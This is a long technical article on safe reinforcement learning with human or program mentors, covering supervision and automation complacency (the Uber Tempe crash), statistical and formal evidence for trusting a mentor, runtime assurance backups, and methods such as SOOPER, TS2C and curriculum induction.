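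The robot learned by imitation and never tried new actions to see whether they would earn more reward. Its success is evidence that people can pass on a delicate skill through demonstrations, but not that a surgeon could keep an exploring robot safe. Nobody had to take over during the tests, so they provide no evidence about human takeovers either.

Krieger wants surgeons to supervise such robots at all times. He suggests that late in the day, when surgeons may be tired, they could watch the robot do parts of an operation and step in if necessary. Watching is less work than operating, but people are often bad at it.

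### Watching a machine that rarely fails

On the night of the Tempe crash, the car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour with an operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. With each change, it treated her as a new object and didn't use her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly.

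About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to then hold off hard braking for one second, both to guard against false alarms and to give the operator time to take control. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A human mentor could therefore have prevented the death, but only by spotting the danger well before the software did. This operator had spent nearly a third of the 19-minute trip looking down. On her previous pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds.

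Watching a video at work was an obvious breach of duty, and the NTSB named the employee's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. But it also described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it usually works. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB criticised the company for failing to recognise the risk and take effective measures against it.

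The NTSB draws on a large body of research about people's ability to monitor automation for failures, and concludes that "humans are very poor at this task". Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues found complacency in a simulated industrial monitoring task in 1993 and in air traffic control in 2001, and other studies found it in aviation accidents. People are less complacent in simple tasks, but they are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails, so they can become worse monitors as a machine becomes more reliable.

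Most of this evidence is about systems in use rather than in training. The NTSB also found inattention and overreliance on automation in two crashes of cars with driver assistance, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. The car in Tempe was still in development, but it wasn't exploring the way a reinforcement learner does. How far the findings apply to a learner depends on the stage of training and what the mentor has to do.

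Early in training, complacency is probably a small problem. The learner makes so many mistakes that its mentor has to stay alert, like the person who drove for 28% of the steps in the HACO experiment. As the learner improves, the mentor's job becomes more like the Uber operator's. In the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a person watching the trained learner would have waited about 22 hours between attempted catastrophes. The mentor may also have less reason to trust a good record, because a learner that is still changing can fail in new ways.

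A mentor like Mentee's doesn't have to watch, since the learner decides when to ask for help. This avoids the problem of vigilance but makes handovers harder. The attentive operator in the NTSB's estimate would already have been watching the road. Someone doing other work when the learner called would first have to find out what was happening, and a few seconds may not be enough. A learner that chooses between medical treatments can wait for an answer, but one that drives a car has to ask long before the danger is close, or be able to stop safely until the mentor is ready.

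### The cost of attention

A human mentor has to spend time watching the learner even when they don't intervene. In the HACO experiments, each session lasted about an hour, and participants then rested for at least three hours. On that schedule, supervising one learner around the clock would take four people. HACO didn't require this because it needed so few steps. At the same speed, supervising the million steps that the learners without a human needed would take about 28 hours.

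In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Liu and colleagues argue that fatigue, slow reactions and high costs create a "human bottleneck", limiting how long and on what scale people can supervise training. They have an interest in this argument because their own system, AutoSERL, is designed to work without a human in the loop. But some experts are clearly in short supply. Hansen and colleagues cite a forecast that the United States will be short of about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030. Supervising a learner also takes surgeons' time away from patients.

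Researchers often measure human effort by counting interventions, which can understate the work of supervision. On five tasks with a real robot arm, the automated helper in *UniIntervene* reduced human interventions by 57% compared with HIL-SERL, a method in which a person corrects the robot as it learns. It also raised the average success rate by 8.6%. But this measure of effort includes only the steps that a person controls. The *UniIntervene++* experiments use the same kind of measure, and there too a human could override the robot at any time. If that person has to watch throughout, fewer interventions don't mean fewer hours of work, and they may make it harder to pay attention.

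A second person can guard against lapses but doubles the hours of work. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut to one safety driver per car less than five months before the Tempe crash, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. A colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed that the operator was watching a video.

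## When can an existing agent be trusted as the mentor?

A program doesn't get tired or distracted, and copies of it can supervise a thousand learners at once. But people usually judge a program by how it behaves when it runs alone, whereas a mentor has to take over from a learner. Cohen and colleagues suggest using an existing agent that people trust to be safe "in some task-specific sense", but they don't define that sense.

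### What a claim of safety has to specify

To say that a program is safe at a task, one has to say which failures it avoids, on which task, from which starting states and for how long. The full claim looks like this:

P(a failure on list F happens within T steps | the program starts in state s) ≤ δ, for every state s in the set S

Here δ is the risk people are willing to accept, and the probability applies to one task under stated conditions, such as driving a particular car on dry or wet roads.

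A change to any part of the claim can make it false. If F contains only collisions, a warehouse robot can satisfy the claim and still drop boxes on people. Because small risks add up, a program may be safe enough to run for an afternoon but not for a month.

People most often forget S. Suppose a program drives a delivery van in town. It never exceeds 50 km/h and detects obstacles 40 metres ahead, and the van's brakes decelerate it at 5 m/s² on a wet road. The van's stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2a), where a is the deceleration. At 50 km/h that is about 19 metres, so the program always stops in time, and it may have done so for years.

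Now a learner drives the van at 80 km/h and hands control to the program. At that speed, the van needs about 49 metres to stop. When an obstacle comes into view at 40 metres, the program brakes as hard as it can but still hits it at about 35 km/h. The program's record covered only situations that its own driving had led to, like the record of the careful pilot who never flew low towards a mountain.

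### States from which the mentor can recover

A state is recoverable for a mentor if the mentor would avoid failure with probability at least 1 − δ after taking over there and keeping control. In the van example, a state with an obstacle in view is recoverable if the obstacle is at least v²/(2a) away.

The learner has to hand over control while the mentor can still recover, so it must look one step ahead. Suppose the learner is driving at 80 km/h, makes a decision every half second, and has better sensors than the program, so it can tell the program about an obstacle 60 metres away. The program needs 49.4 metres to stop, so it can still stop in time. But the van will travel 11.1 metres before the learner's next decision, leaving 48.9 metres, which is too short for the program to stop. The program must therefore take over now, at 60 metres.

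Mentors differ in which states they can recover from. A program that can swerve as well as brake might save the van from 45 metres. With such a mentor, the learner can safely try more things before it has to hand over. So of two programs, the one that does the task better may be the worse mentor if it copes badly with unusual situations.

Mentee doesn't check whether a state is recoverable, so it may defer long before there is any danger or after it is too late.

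### A clean record

The most common reason for trusting a program is that it has run for a long time without an accident. How much this proves depends on the number of trials. Suppose the program has been through n trials without a failure, the trials were independent, and each had the same chance p of failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

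(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true risk per trial were higher than 3/n, n trials without a failure would occur less than one time in 20. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about one in 1,000. After 3 million, it is about one in a million. A mentor's risk per deferral must be roughly that low to keep the total risk over 10,000 deferrals below 1%. A single failure among the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

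Programs are much easier to test than human experts. If each trial takes a minute, 3 million trials take 50,000 hours. That is about 25 years of full-time work for a human expert, but a thousand copies of a program running in a simulator could finish in just over two days. Testers can also start a program in any state, including states that would be too dangerous for a person.

It is hard to ensure that the trials are independent and resemble what the mentor will face. Three million steps of one uneventful flight are closer to a single trial than to 3 million. A record from one set of conditions may also be weak evidence about another, as Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) found with simulated diabetes patients in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

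Eight learning methods designed for safety were used to train controllers that recommend insulin doses and meals. Each controller learned on a single simulated patient. The targets were to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 80% of the time, and to keep a risk index, which rises when glucose gets dangerously low or high, below 5. On the patients used in training, seven of the eight methods met both targets on average. On new patients, whose bodies responded differently to insulin, none of the seven met either target, and time in the safe range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth method did badly on both groups of patients.

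Training on one patient is a severe limitation, and a developer would normally use many. The controllers also trained on single days but were evaluated over seven, so the longer period may have contributed to the drop. Still, more days of testing on the original patient wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they would have shrunk the 3/n bound only for that patient.

To test how a mentor handles handovers, testers should start trials from the states in which the learner is likely to call on it. The best way to find these states is to collect them from the learner. Testers have to keep collecting new ones because the states change as the learner changes.

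### A mathematical proof

Formal verification uses proof instead of trials. Engineers model the controller and its surroundings mathematically, list the starting states and the failures, and prove that no sequence of events in the model leads from a starting state to a failure. The proof covers rare events that testing might miss. It can also cover every recoverable state at once, which makes it well suited to the handover problem.

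But the model always leaves things out. A proof that the delivery van stops in time would assume a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared. On ice the figure might be 2, and the van would then need 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h, more than the 40 it can see. The proof would still be correct given its assumption, but the assumption would be false on that road. The model might also leave out worn brakes, a sensor that reports the wrong distance, or a child who steps out ten metres ahead.

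A short theorem by Kwon and colleagues makes this dependence explicit. Their "shield" is a program that checks a controller's recommendations by forecasting what each one would do to the patient's glucose. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the forecast period. If the shield permits only actions for which the forecast stays at or above 70 + ε, then

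P(true glucose stays at or above 70) ≥ 1 − α

for any action it permits. They set the threshold at 80, which allows for an overestimate of 10. In the simulator, forecasts up to two hours ahead were off by only about 3 mg/dL on average. That is encouraging, but the theorem needs a limit on the largest overestimate in the period, and the average error doesn't provide one. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate the forecasts.

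The tested shield is more lenient than the one in the theorem. It makes risky actions less likely but doesn't rule them out, and it suspends its forecast check when glucose is between 60 and 80 because small errors in that range made it overreact. There may be good practical reasons for both choices, but the theorem doesn't cover a shield with these changes. Anyone who relies on a verified mentor should check that the program in use is the one the proof covers.

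The shield still raised time in the safe glucose range by about 14 percentage points for two of the better controllers in simulated patients with type 2 diabetes who used insulin pumps. The gains were smaller in similar patients without pumps, and with three of the eight methods, glucose swung more widely than before.

### A backup controller built for emergencies

Nobody can verify a learner that changes every day. Engineers who have to use a complicated or untrusted controller often use runtime assurance, which adds a simpler backup controller and a simpler monitor. The monitor switches to the backup when the main controller is about to take the system into a state from which the backup can't bring it to safety. The engineers then have to verify only the backup and the monitor.

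The F-16 fighter has a system of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and continually calculates what would happen if it began its escape manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up hard. When the manoeuvre would only just clear the ground, the system takes control, performs it and returns the aircraft to the pilot. It waits this long because fighter pilots often have to fly low, and a system that interrupted them too early would be a nuisance or even a danger.

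This is an example of a mentor that is safe but not very good. It can perform only one manoeuvre and couldn't complete a mission. It protects against flying into the ground, but not against hitting another aircraft or running out of fuel, and that protection depends on the map being right.

The US Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots, including some who had lost consciousness. Each rescue was a real handover, so these cases are better evidence than thousands of uneventful flights. But to estimate the failure rate, one also needs the number of times the system should have acted and didn't. Even ten rescues without a miss would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. Most of the confidence in such a system therefore has to come from simulation, test flights and analysis.

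A simple backup can be a bad one. Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield with fixed rules, modelled on a safety feature of real insulin pumps that suspends insulin when glucose is low. It often left patients worse off than having no shield. When glucose was high, the rules required a large dose of insulin, which could push glucose too low. The rules then required food, which pushed it up again. Each rule makes sense by itself, but together they caused large swings in glucose. The fixed rules did better than the forecasting shield only when the underlying controller was very poor.

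The ground collision system's task is easier because one pull-up usually ends the emergency. A glucose correction takes effect hours later, when the backup may already have made another. A backup for a slow process like this has to be safe over a whole series of interventions, so testing each intervention separately isn't enough.

A learner may also demand more of a backup than a pilot does, because it may come to depend on being rescued, as one did in Li and colleagues' simulator when it drove at the edge of the road.

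### Starting from a policy that is known to be safe

In constrained reinforcement learning, every action has a reward and a cost, which measures harm. The learner must earn as much reward as it can while keeping the total expected cost below a limit. Several methods start from a policy known to be safe, and their proofs show how such a policy helps and how safe it has to be.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, consider a learner that acts in episodes of H steps, each starting from a state drawn from a known probability distribution. A policy is "strictly safe" if its expected total cost over an episode, c₀, is below the limit τ. This definition specifies what counts as a failure, the starting states and the period, as a claim of safety should. But it limits only the average cost. If the limit is 1 unit of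 damage per trip, a policy that does no damage on 99 trips out of 100 and 50 units on the other has an expected cost of 0.5 and counts as strictly safe.

The learner knows a strictly safe policy and its expected cost, but doesn't know how its environment works. It proceeds as follows:

1. It follows the safe policy and records what happens.
2. After each episode it makes a pessimistic estimate of the safe policy's cost, adding a margin for everything it is still unsure about. The margin shrinks as it gathers data.
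3. When this estimate falls below (τ + c₀)/2, halfway between the policy's true cost and the limit, the learner may start using other policies.
4. From then on it considers only policies whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. Among these, it picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

The pessimism about cost keeps it safe, and the optimism about reward makes it explore. Liu and colleagues prove that, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The total reward lost over K episodes, compared with the best policy within the limit, grows roughly as

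√K / (τ − c₀)

so the average loss per episode goes to zero.

The denominator is the mentor's safety margin. If the limit is 1, a mentor with an expected cost of 0.6 has a margin of 0.4, and one with an expected cost of 0.96 has a margin of 0.04. Both are safe, but with the second mentor, the term in the bound on lost reward that grows with √K is ten times as large, and another term, which doesn't grow with √K, is a hundred times as large. The increase is a hundredfold in that other term because the learner has to estimate the cost to within half the margin before it may try anything else, and an estimate ten times as precise takes about a hundred times as much data. A mentor that is only just safe enough is therefore of limited use, even if it earns more reward than a more cautious one.

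Liu and colleagues also consider a learner that knows a strictly safe policy exists and knows its cost, but doesn't know the policy itself. They prove that the learner's total excess cost stays below a fixed amount, however many episodes there are. Under several earlier methods, the excess could grow with the square root of the number of episodes. But cautious episodes can cancel out harmful ones in this total, and if the harm is irreversible, even one bad episode may be too many. A learner that knows an actual safe policy can follow it until it can judge the alternatives.

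This learner chooses one policy at the start of each episode and follows it until the end. Because the mentor never has to take over partway through, a mentor can be safe in Liu and colleagues' sense even if it would be unable to help in an emergency.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* allows handovers during an episode. Before each action, its learner, SOOPER, adds up

(cost so far) + (predicted cost if it takes the action and the mentor then takes over)

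The prediction is again pessimistic. The learner acts if the sum is below the limit, and otherwise the mentor does. For example, with a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the learner may take an action if the mentor would add at most 5 afterwards, but not if it might add 7. (The actual formula gives less weight to later costs.) This is the same rule as for the van, but with a cost limit instead of a collision to avoid. The learner may leave the mentor's usual routes, as long as the mentor could still finish the episode within the limit.

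In return, the mentor must meet a much stricter condition. It must be safe when it starts from the usual states, in every version of the environment that the learner initially considers possible. It must also limit future cost at least as well as the best policy that stays within the cost limit, in every state, including those it would never enter by itself. The mentor can be mediocre at earning reward. The paper's proof also requires the learner to know how uncertain its predictions are, since an overconfident learner would call the mentor too late.

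An earlier method, MASE, relied on an emergency stop that could in effect freeze time in any state. Such a stop makes every state recoverable, but few real systems have one.

SOOPER also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The mentor was a cautious policy trained in a simulator that didn't exactly match the real car. In all five training runs, the car stayed within its cost limit throughout and ended up with about twice the mentor's reward. The controls ran at 60 steps per second, far too fast for a human mentor to make a decision at each step. However, the car was reset before each episode, and the paper lists learning without resets as an open problem. Another is how to guarantee that the learner avoids particular states, rather than only keeping the expected cost low.

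A team without a safe program can sometimes train one from recorded data. In a simulated navigation task, the same researchers trained a cautious policy on 2 million recorded steps, without any new trial and error. SOOPER then improved on that policy while staying within the limit.

### Moving a mentor to a new task

A program that people trust on one task may not be a safe mentor on a similar one, even if it can clearly do the new task. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* They compare students that imitate a safe teacher with students that imitate an unsafe one, and test both on tasks they haven't seen.

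Their theory concerns a simple system from control theory. The state x changes according to

x_{t+1} = A·x_t + B·u_t + D·w_t

where u is the controller's action and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The matrix A describes how much of the present state carries over to the next step, B how strongly actions affect the state, and D how strongly disturbances do. The reward at each step is

−xᵀQx − uᵀRu

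so the controller should keep the state close to zero without using too much effort. The matrix Q says which parts of the state matter most, and each Q is a different task. R is the price of effort and stays fixed.

The unsafe teacher is designed for random disturbances that average zero, while the safe teacher is designed for the worst disturbances of a given total size. In both cases, the best action is the state multiplied by a matrix K(Q) that depends on the task Q. A student that faces new tasks must learn how K changes with Q.

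How difficult this is depends on the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in K per unit of change in Q. If it is 2, the right controllers for two tasks that differ by 0.1 can differ by at most 0.2. If it is 10, they can differ by 1, and knowing the answer to one task is much less help with the other. Slutzky and colleagues prove that

Lip(safe) ≥ [ α³ / ( ‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖) ) ] · Lip(unsafe)

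Here ‖·‖ measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the system's matrices align with one another. The proof assumes that the system settles quickly by itself and that its matrices have a special symmetric form.

The factor in square brackets can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be below 1, in which case the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder. With values from the researchers' simulations (α = 0.9, ‖B‖ = 0.5 and ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1), the factor is 0.243/‖A‖, which is about 5 when ‖A‖ is 0.05 but only 0.7 when ‖A‖ is 0.35. In the simulations, the safe controller consistently had the larger constant, even for random systems that didn't meet the proof's assumptions. So the pattern seems to be more general than the theorem, at least for systems of this kind.

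They then ran two more realistic experiments. One used a simulated 27-gram quadcopter, which had two seconds to fly towards a target. One safe teacher had learned to avoid 25 forbidden cubes in the air. Another had learned to cope with an opponent that pushed the quadcopter with a force of up to a fifth of its weight. The unsafe teacher ignored both dangers. The students learned from flights to 30 targets and were tested on ten others.

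The other experiment used a language model that filled in customer records through a web browser. The teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without seven safety rules in its instructions. One rule was to warn the user before saving personal information, and another was to flag phone numbers that didn't have ten digits. The student was a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. It learned from 24 types of task, such as creating an account or updating a contact, and was tested on six others. It never saw the rules, so it had to learn them from the teacher's behaviour.

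| Setting | Teacher | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 0.02% | 40% |
| Linear control | Unsafe | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden cubes | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter | Safe, copes with pushes | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| Customer records | Safe | 16% | 26% |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 16% | 17% |

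For the linear system and the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's, relative to the size of the teacher's action. For customer records, it is the share of the student's actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's. Students of safe and unsafe teachers did about equally well on familiar tasks, but students of safe teachers made many more errors on new ones.

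The quadcopter example suggests why. A teacher that ignores obstacles flies roughly straight at its target, so a small change in the target changes the path only slightly. But a teacher that avoids the cubes may pass to the left of one for one target and to the right for another nearby. A student that has seen only a few targets can't easily tell where the path switches sides.

These results don't show that a safe mentor becomes unsafe on a new task. The students did worse, while the teachers worked only in familiar conditions. The quadcopter teachers had trained on the ten targets that were new to the students, and GPT-5.2 was given the rules every time. Slutzky and colleagues also measured how closely the students copied their teachers, not how often the students did something dangerous. Some of the errors may have been harmless, and a single serious one would hardly change the average.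 They also didn't test whether the customer-records student would have done better if told the rules, which would be the obvious thing to try in practice.

The findings matter most when the mentor itself learned to be safe by imitating people or other programs, as many existing agents did. One example is the Blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained on human vetoes. Doing a new task well is poor evidence that such an agent will do it safely, because its skill may carry over without its caution. Kwon and colleagues' results suggest the same thing more directly, since they measured the safety of the controllers themselves, although their study changed the patient rather than the task.

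The findings also matter for a learner that tries to predict its mentor to ask for help less often, like Plaut and colleagues' learner. A careful mentor may be harder to predict on a new task than a careless one, in which case the learner would need to ask more often.

A backup like the F-16's is less exposed to this problem. Its escape manoeuvre doesn't depend on what the pilot is trying to do, so a new mission over mapped terrain doesn't require it to generalise as Slutzky and colleagues' students had to. It would have to generalise if it were used on a new aircraft, because the same pull-up might no longer clear the ground.

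## Can a learner surpass a safe but mediocre mentor?

The existing agents that are easiest to trust are often poor at the task. The F-16's collision avoidance system, for example, can pull up in time but can't fly a mission. Training with such a mentor is worthwhile only if the learner ends up better than the mentor. A learner can do this. On the grid, Mentee earned more than its mentor by returning to dispensers that the mentor only wandered through. How much better a learner becomes depends on what the mentor shows it and when the mentor overrides it.

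### What a mediocre mentor doesn't show

Mentee's mentor moved at random, so it eventually went almost everywhere it could safely go. A mentor that only circled the same few cells would be just as safe, but it would never show Mentee a dispenser outside them. If two mentors are equally safe and equally poor at the task, the one with more varied behaviour is probably the better choice.

A mentor that acts randomly takes a long time to demonstrate anything complicated. Suppose a reward requires ten particular moves in a row, and the mentor makes each one correctly a quarter of the time. It will complete the sequence about once in a million attempts. Kosoy's condition that the mentor must have some chance of acting optimally in every state doesn't remove this problem if the chance is tiny.

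Even a perfect mentor can leave out something the learner needs. *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small maze named Tiger Door. The maze has a goal and a trap, which swap places at random between episodes. The mentor can see which is which and walks straight to the goal. The learner can tell them apart only after touching a button. The mentor has no reason to touch the button, so a learner that only copies the mentor never touches it either, and it reaches the goal half the time.

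The same thing happened with a simulated robot hand that had to turn a pen to a given position. The mentor had access to the pen's position and succeeded 78% of the time. A learner with only touch sensors succeeded 54% of the time by copying the mentor and 47% by learning from reward alone. When it combined the two, it reached 73%.

### Two rules for overriding the learner

A mentor can also hold a learner back by stopping it from trying anything different. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car behind a slow vehicle. The mentor, a cautious program, monitors every step and can replace the learner's action with its own. The learner would overtake, but the mentor would stay behind.

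Under an action-based rule, the mentor intervenes when the learner is unlikely to do what the mentor would do:

average of log π(a | s) over the mentor's possible actions a < ε

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s, and ε is a threshold. If the mentor always stays behind and ε = log 0.1 (about −2.3), the mentor intervenes whenever the learner has less than a 10% chance of staying behind, so it always stops a learner that is very likely to overtake.

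Xue and colleagues prove that the learner and mentor together then earn about as much as the mentor would alone:

|J(together) − J(mentor)| ≤ √2 · (1 − β) · R_max · √(H − ε) / (1 − γ)²

J is the expected total reward, discounted by γ per step, and R_max is the largest reward possible in one step. H is the entropy of the mentor's choices, which is zero if the mentor always does the same thing. β is an intervention rate, roughly the share of steps on which the mentor is in control, and is unrelated to Mentee's deferral probability. The bound holds in both directions, so the pair can't do much worse or much better than the mentor.

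This bound is very loose. With a γ of 0.99, the threshold above and a mentor in control 95% of the time, it allows a difference of about 1,070 times R_max, but no policy can earn more than 100 times R_max. The overtaking example is therefore a better argument than the formula for the claim that this rule caps performance.

The alternative is a value-based rule, under which the mentor intervenes only if

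V(s) − average of Q(s, a) over the learner's possible actions a > ε

V(s) is the expected total reward if the mentor controls the car from now on. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the car first takes action a and the mentor controls it after that. The threshold ε is now an amount of reward.

Suppose staying behind has a value of 60. If the learner starts to pull out and the mentor takes over and steers back into the lane, the value is 59.5. With an ε of 1.2, the mentor doesn't intervene, and the learner can continue overtaking as long as each further step also lowers the value only slightly. If another car is approaching and the same move has a value of only 20, the mentor stops it.

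Xue and colleagues explain that the value-based rule, which is more permissive, allows overtaking because it brings a high return. But Q assumes that the mentor takes over after one step, so it doesn't account for the learner's ability to finish the manoeuvre well. A mentor that handles handovers badly can therefore still hold the learner back. For example, if the mentor brakes in the middle of the road whenever it finds itself in the overtaking lane, pulling out will look dangerous, and the learner may never overtake.

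### How much the value-based rule permits

The guarantee for this rule is

J(together) ≥ J(mentor) − (1 − β) · ε / (1 − γ)

with no upper limit on what the pair can earn. The learner may give up as much as ε on each step it controls, and these losses add up. Here are some sample values:

| Discount factor γ | Threshold ε | Intervention rate β | Permitted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 114 |
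| 0.99 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 11.4 |
| 0.999 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 1,140 |

The first row has the discount factor and threshold from the paper's driving experiments, in which Xue and colleagues kept the average intervention rate below 5%. The permitted loss of 114 is nearly six times the bonus of 20 for reaching the destination. The mentor should also intervene less as the learner improves, and fewer interventions make the guarantee weaker.

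Xue and colleagues define β so that an intervention counts more when the two policies differ more, but the proof works most directly if β is the share of steps that the mentor controls, with later steps discounted. The paper's appendix also gives the bound without the factor 1 − β, and this version holds for any rate.

A more serious concern is that safety now depends on an estimate of value. The action-based rule mainly requires people to trust what the mentor does, but under the value-based rule the car can crash even if the mentor drives flawlessly, because the estimated value of the learner's move may be too high. Xue and colleagues get their estimates from ten neural networks trained on 50,000 steps of the mentor's driving. The mentor also intervenes when these estimates differ too much, which is sensible in unfamiliar situations. But all ten networks learned from the same data, so they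 may make the same mistake.

The networks also need data on what happens when the car does something unusual, so the researchers added random noise to the mentor's actions while collecting this data. This is fine in a simulator, but in a real car the noise could make a safe mentor unsafe before the learner starts.

To take safety into account, Xue and colleagues subtract η points from the reward for each unit of safety cost, such as a crash or leaving the lane. If C is the expected total cost, also discounted, then

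C(together) ≤ C(mentor) + (1 − β) · ε / (η(1 − γ)) + [J(together) − J(mentor)] / η

The last term grows as the pair earns more than the mentor. With η at 10, a mentor's cost of 2 and the other settings from the first row of the table, the limit on cost is 13.4 if the pair earns the same reward as the mentor. The limit rises by one crash for every 10 points the pair earns beyond that, so it reaches 18.4 if the pair earns 50 points more.

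Letting reward offset harm may be acceptable for scratched bumpers, but not for a crash that kills someone. A larger η makes the limit stricter, but reward can still offset harm at some rate. So the guarantee is weakest when the learner does much better than its mentor, which is what people want.

### Experiments with mentors of different quality

Xue and colleagues built the value-based rule into a method called TS2C (Teacher-Student Shared Control) and tested it in a driving simulator. They trained a driving program in the ordinary way and saved copies at different stages to serve as good, mediocre and poor mentors. The learners practised on 100 road scenes and then drove alone on 50 new ones.

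With TS2C, the learner reached about the same reward within 200,000 steps under all three mentors, and it surpassed the weaker ones. The mediocre and poor mentors clearly held back learners trained with EGPO, an earlier method with a rule much like the action-based one, and with Importance Advising, in which the mentor steps in when its choice of action matters most. TS2C also had a lower safety cost during training than either method. With the mediocre mentor, its learner earned more reward and had a lower safety cost during training than two standard algorithms that learned without a mentor.

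The rule seems to explain much of the difference, since TS2C did poorly with an action-based rule. But an action-based rule isn't always worse. EGPO, which uses one, did best on a simple balancing task where the learner controls only one number, probably because small corrections to an imperfect mentor were enough.

These results are encouraging, but they don't quite answer the question about a safe but mediocre mentor, because a half-trained driving program is probably both slower to arrive and more likely to crash than a fully trained one. A better test would use a very safe, very slow mentor and check whether the learner gets faster without crashing more than its mentor.

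Shenfeld and colleagues let the learner decide how much to rely on its mentor. Their method trains two policies, one on reward alone and one on reward plus a bonus for agreeing with the mentor. If the policy with the bonus earns more, the bonus grows. If it earns less, the bonus shrinks. The results below are success rates after training, averaged over ten runs:

| Mentor's success rate | Learner's success rate in Tiger Door | Learner's success rate in Lava Crossing |
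|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 97% |
| 40% | 100% | 65% |

Lava Crossing is the harder task, and a learner without a mentor never succeeded at it. Even a mentor that failed more than half the time was very useful there. The learner still did worse with a worse mentor, so the mentor's quality mattered when reward alone gave little guidance. Shenfeld and colleagues also warn that a learner may get stuck near its mentor's behaviour if every small departure from it makes things worse at first.

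However, this is evidence about reward, not safety. The mentor in this method suggests actions but never takes control. Half of the training episodes come from the policy that learns from reward alone, which can walk into any trap in the maze. Using the same method in a real factory would require a separate safeguard.

Newer studies support the main finding and focus more on safety. The strongest example is SOOPER's race car, which earned twice its cautious mentor's reward while staying within its cost limit. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to change lanes on a motorway. Its mentor had learned in a simpler environment, where it was rewarded only for moving around. The mentor took over when the safety cost was too high, and the threshold for intervening changed as the learner's recent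 record improved. The learner drove 6.9% faster on average and had 75% fewer crashes than a car trained with a standard safe learning method and no mentor.

### Narrow and wide limits

A mentor doesn't need to be able to do the task if it can rescue the learner. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then by running alongside, and later with only knee and elbow pads, none of which requires the adult to know how to cycle.

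In one of their experiments, the learner had to land a spacecraft in a simulator. It couldn't sense its distance from the ground, which was rugged except for a flat landing pad. An automatic mentor rescued the craft whenever it crossed a funnel-shaped boundary around the pad or came in too fast or too tilted. The researchers tried a narrow funnel, a wide funnel, and a curriculum that started with the narrow one and later switched to the wide one. They then removed the mentor and tested the learners:

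| Limits in training | Failures in training | Successful landings afterwards | Failures afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Wide | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |
| None | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |

The narrow funnel made learning fast at first, because the craft was always close to where it needed to be. But the learner stopped improving early, because it never experienced most of the situations it could get into. The wide funnel was more like the real task but slower to learn from. The curriculum led to almost the same performance as learning without a mentor, with fewer than two failures during training instead of more than 1,200.

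Neither kind of limit is always better by itself. When the learner used a simpler neural network, the narrow funnel led to 83% successful landings and the wide one to 67%. The curriculum still did best, at 92%. But finding a good curriculum takes practice on other learners. To find one for another experiment, a walk across a frozen lake, the researchers trained 30 learners.

The rescues were also unrealistically good, because the mentor could move the craft to a safe position and set its speed to zero. A real rescue takes time and fuel, and may fail.

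*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that overriding a learner's actions doesn't have to limit its performance. A "perfect" safety filter changes an action only if the action could take the learner out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. The paper proves that the best policy for a learner with this filter earns as much, in the long run, as the best policy that never causes a failure. The cautious mentor in the overtaking example holds the learner back because it overrides safe actions.

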